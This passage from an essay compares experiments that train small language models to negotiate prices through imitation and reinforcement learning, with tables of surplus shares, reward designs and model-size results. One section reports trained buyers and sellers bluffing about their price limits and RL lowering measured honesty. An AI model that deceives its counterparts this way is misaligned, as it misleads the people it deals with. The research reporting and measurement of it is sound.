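| 8B buyer | 22.4% × 70.0% = 15.7% | 40.8% × 86.3% = 35.2% | 20.4% × 69.8% = 14.2% |
| 8B seller | 32.5% × 80.0% = 26.0% | 60.6% × 70.3% = 42.5% | 31.7% × 78.3% = 24.8% |
| 14B buyer | 23.3% × 97.3% = 22.7% | 44.8% × 71.8% = 32.1% | 22.0% × 95.5% = 21.0% |
| 14B seller | 39.4% × 97.3% = 38.3% | 58.0% × 49.3% = 28.6% | 40.2% × 99.0% = 39.8% |

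Imitation raised the average share in three cases out of four, and more than doubled it for the 8B buyer. The average share fell for the 14B seller, which got much better prices but lost half its deals. It earned a 58.0% share per deal, so it would have needed a deal rate of 66% to match the untrained version's average. The same three cases improved against o3-mini, which was not used in training, with the 8B buyer's average share rising from 7.4% to 28.6%.

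These are strong results for a method that never uses the reward during training. GPT-4.1, playing the buyer against the same seller on the same items, averaged 37.0%, so imitation brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4.1's performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22.9%. The 8B buyer improved most on the cheapest fifth of the items, where it had been weakest. Its share of the surplus in deals with o3-mini on those items rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, which suggests that it had learned to scale its offers to the price instead of memorizing amounts.

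The benchmark tested DeepSeek-V3 but not DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell whether the small models did worse than, as well as or better than their demonstrator.

RL then removed the gains. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which scored surplus as 0 both when a model sensibly walked away and when it made a deal at a loss. Suppose a seller should accept no less than $1,100 and a buyer should pay no more than $850. If the seller accepts $850, it loses $250 but gets the same reward as for leaving. When a deal is possible, closing it usually earns more reward than leaving, so they argue that RL taught the models to close deals.

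This explanation fits the loss-making sales well. When no price suited both sides, the untrained 8B seller accepted a loss in 4.0% of negotiations with GPT-4.1. The rate fell to 0.5% after imitation training and returned to 4.0% after RL. Against o3-mini, RL raised it to 6.5%, above the untrained seller's rate.

A bias towards closing deals can't fully explain the poor prices. A failed negotiation earns a surplus reward of 0, so the average reward is the buyer's average share of the surplus in completed deals multiplied by the deal rate. RL should have raised this average, but it cut the 8B buyer's from 35.2% to 14.2%. This buyer also closed fewer deals after RL, although a bias towards closing should have led it to close more.

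### Comparing the two rewards

The two experiments used the same training method on models from the same family but got opposite results. Their rewards differ less than one might expect.

| Event | Liu and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deal within the agent's limit | Surplus share, 0 to 1 | Surplus share, 0 to 1 |
| Walkaway | 0 | 0 |
| Deal beyond the agent's limit | Below 0, down to −1 | 0 |
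| Faulty format or command | −1, and the negotiation ends | Loses part of a bonus worth up to 1 |
| Offers consistent with earlier ones | No effect | Bonus of up to 0.5 |

The first two rows are identical, so the zero for walking away can't explain why the experiments turned out differently. The third row explains why one buyer stopped breaking its budget while the other project's 8B seller went back to selling at a loss.

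The bonuses in the last two rows are a more likely cause of the poor prices. If all eight negotiations for an item earn the full 1.5 points, the bonus has no effect on training, because GRPO uses only the differences between their rewards. The bonus does affect training when hard bargaining creates more chances to lose part of it.

The buyer in the cologne example might negotiate in two ways. In the first attempt, it accepts $50 immediately, for a surplus share of 0.18. In the second, it bargains the price down to $40, for a share of 0.49, but one of its five commands fails and it once offers less than an amount the seller has already refused. Under the reward of Bergemann and colleagues, the first attempt earns 1.5 + 0.18 = 1.68 points and the second earns 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.49 = 1.64, so training would favour paying $10 more. If the surplus share were the only reward, the second attempt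 would score much higher.

Long negotiations carried another risk. If the text exceeded the model's length limit, the whole negotiation scored 0, at least 1.5 points less than a walkaway without mistakes. This happened in about 3% of negotiations at the start of RL and became rarer as the model learned to finish sooner. Bergemann and colleagues designed the procedure so that these cases would barely affect training, partly on the assumption that 0 was close to the average reward, but it would have been far below average for an agent whose commands worked.

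Neither risk explains why RL returned all four cases almost exactly to where they had started. According to the description of the training, the agent at first rarely completed a negotiation and later had to bring violations of its limit down from over 30%. Yet the imitation models had completed most of their test negotiations in three of the four roles and had broken their limits in at most 1.25% of them. Until someone explains this mismatch, the experiment is weak evidence that RL in general undoes what models learn from imitation.

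The RL stage that Bergemann and colleagues describe also involved less practice. It lasted 58 steps with batches of 128, roughly a quarter of the negotiations that Liu and colleagues' buyer had. A later experiment suggests that this could matter. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller that could send only seven messages to three buyers, and so had to work out which buyer would pay most. In the first 12 steps, the seller learned to stop selling below cost. Over the next 18, its deal rate rose from 46% to 62%, but it earned very little per sale. Its profit grew only after step 30, from about 15% of the gap between its cost and the list price to 68%, so a run that ended at step 30 would have suggested that RL teaches a model to close deals at poor prices.

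The small size of Bergemann and colleagues' models is probably not the obstacle. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B using RL without an imitation stage, rewarding it with its share of the surplus, or 0 if there was no deal. As a buyer, its share rose by 10 to 14 percentage points when neither side knew the other's limit, and by 34 to 37 points when it knew the seller's. But its partner was an untrained copy of itself, which is easier to beat than GPT-4.1, and every scenario had a price that suited both sides, so it never had to learn when to leave without a deal.

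Nobody in these studies took a model that had imitated a strong negotiator and trained it further using only its share of the surplus and a penalty for losses as the reward. This simple experiment would show whether imitation and RL really conflict or whether one project's bonuses and training setup caused the apparent conflict.

### Does a larger model learn more?

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 to act as sellers. The task was harder than settling a single price because each contract had seven to ten terms, some on which the sides always disagreed and others on which they could trade. Sellers scored 0 for their worst possible contract, 1 for their best and −0.3 for no deal.

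They trained models of every size with the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's parameters, and then trained new copies at three times that rate. Each seller faced two buyers that were not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 1,152 negotiations.

| Parameters | Score before RL | Gain at the first rate | Gain at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
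| 2.3 billion | 0.423 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the first rate, larger models gained more, and the smallest showed no measurable gain. At the higher rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most, even though it had about half as many training steps. A developer who had tried only the first rate might have concluded that small models can't learn to negotiate.

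The trend with size is also less clear than it looks in the third column. The two smaller models have a different internal design from the two larger ones, and about half of the increase in the gain occurs at the switch between designs. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

The choice of starting model mattered as much as the training. The 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.525 before RL, slightly above Sonnet 5 and Terra in the same role, and 0.601 after RL at the higher rate. The smallest seller reached 0.460 after RL at that rate, well below the 12-billion-parameter model's score before RL.

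This study gives another reason to doubt that rewarding agreement ruins a negotiator's terms. Training penalized the sellers for every failed negotiation, yet they got better contracts. For the two larger models, at least three quarters of the improvement came from terms on which the sides had opposite interests, such as price. At the higher rate, these sellers also learned to name specific terms in their first message. The 12-billion-parameter model did so in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%. A concrete opening demand pulls people's offers towards it and may have done the same to the buyers' offers here, though the researchers couldn't confirm that it caused the gains.

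When they raised the rate to ten times the first one, the smallest model's average score improved by 0.050, but 92% of its messages included fragments of computer code in the text that the buyer read. It also did far better against Terra than against Sonnet 5, probably because it had trained with two earlier GPT models and learned habits that work on GPT models. An average over several buyers can hide this difference, and a test against a single unfamiliar model, such as the GPT-5.4 seller, may miss it too.

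### Bluffing about limits

The buyer in the cologne example said it could go no higher than $30 when its limit was $56. In the multi-buyer experiment, the trained seller told a buyer it couldn't accept less than the list price of $34.99, although its cost was $18.75. Neither reward required or discouraged false statements.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-5.2 rate the agents' honesty about their own limits from 0 to 4. RL lowered the rating by 0.35 points for a trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for a trained seller. Even before any training for bargaining, the five general-purpose models scored only 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew both limits, which corresponds to statements that are misleading but technically true.

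When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller kept its higher prices, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that a buyer trained by RL improves partly through what it writes. A penalty for false statements might therefore reduce the buyer's gains.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. It became an aggressive negotiator in both roles, and the two copies reached fewer deals than untrained ones did. Together they lost up to 14% of the available surplus. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues' best-known agents had the same problem when negotiating with people.

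### The missing tests with people

None of these trained models has bargained with a person. The closest evidence comes from Liao, Tomlin and Klein's item-division experiment, in which a GPT-3.5 model trained on its own successful games scored more points with people, mainly by completing more deals.

The gap matters because every model in these studies was trained against other language models. Some of these partners were fairly tough, such as the buyers in the multi-buyer experiment, which the researchers had already trained with RL. Others gave in far too easily. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, an untrained buyer paid the trained seller, on average, more than the item was worth to the buyer, which few people would keep doing. People are also more likely to walk away after a very ambitious opening offer, such as $10 for a $70 bottle of cologne.

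Liu and colleagues' trained buyer could close fewer deals with people and still do better than GPT-5.4. It captured 83.9% of the surplus in its deals, and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.402 over all its negotiations. If people who agreed to a deal gave the trained buyer equally good prices, its deal rate could fall from 92% to 48% before its average dropped below GPT-5.4's. But people would probably also hold out for more money, and GPT-5.4's results with them might be different too. If the trained buyer captured half the surplus per deal, it would need to close about 80% of its negotiations to keep its lead over GPT-5.4's current average.
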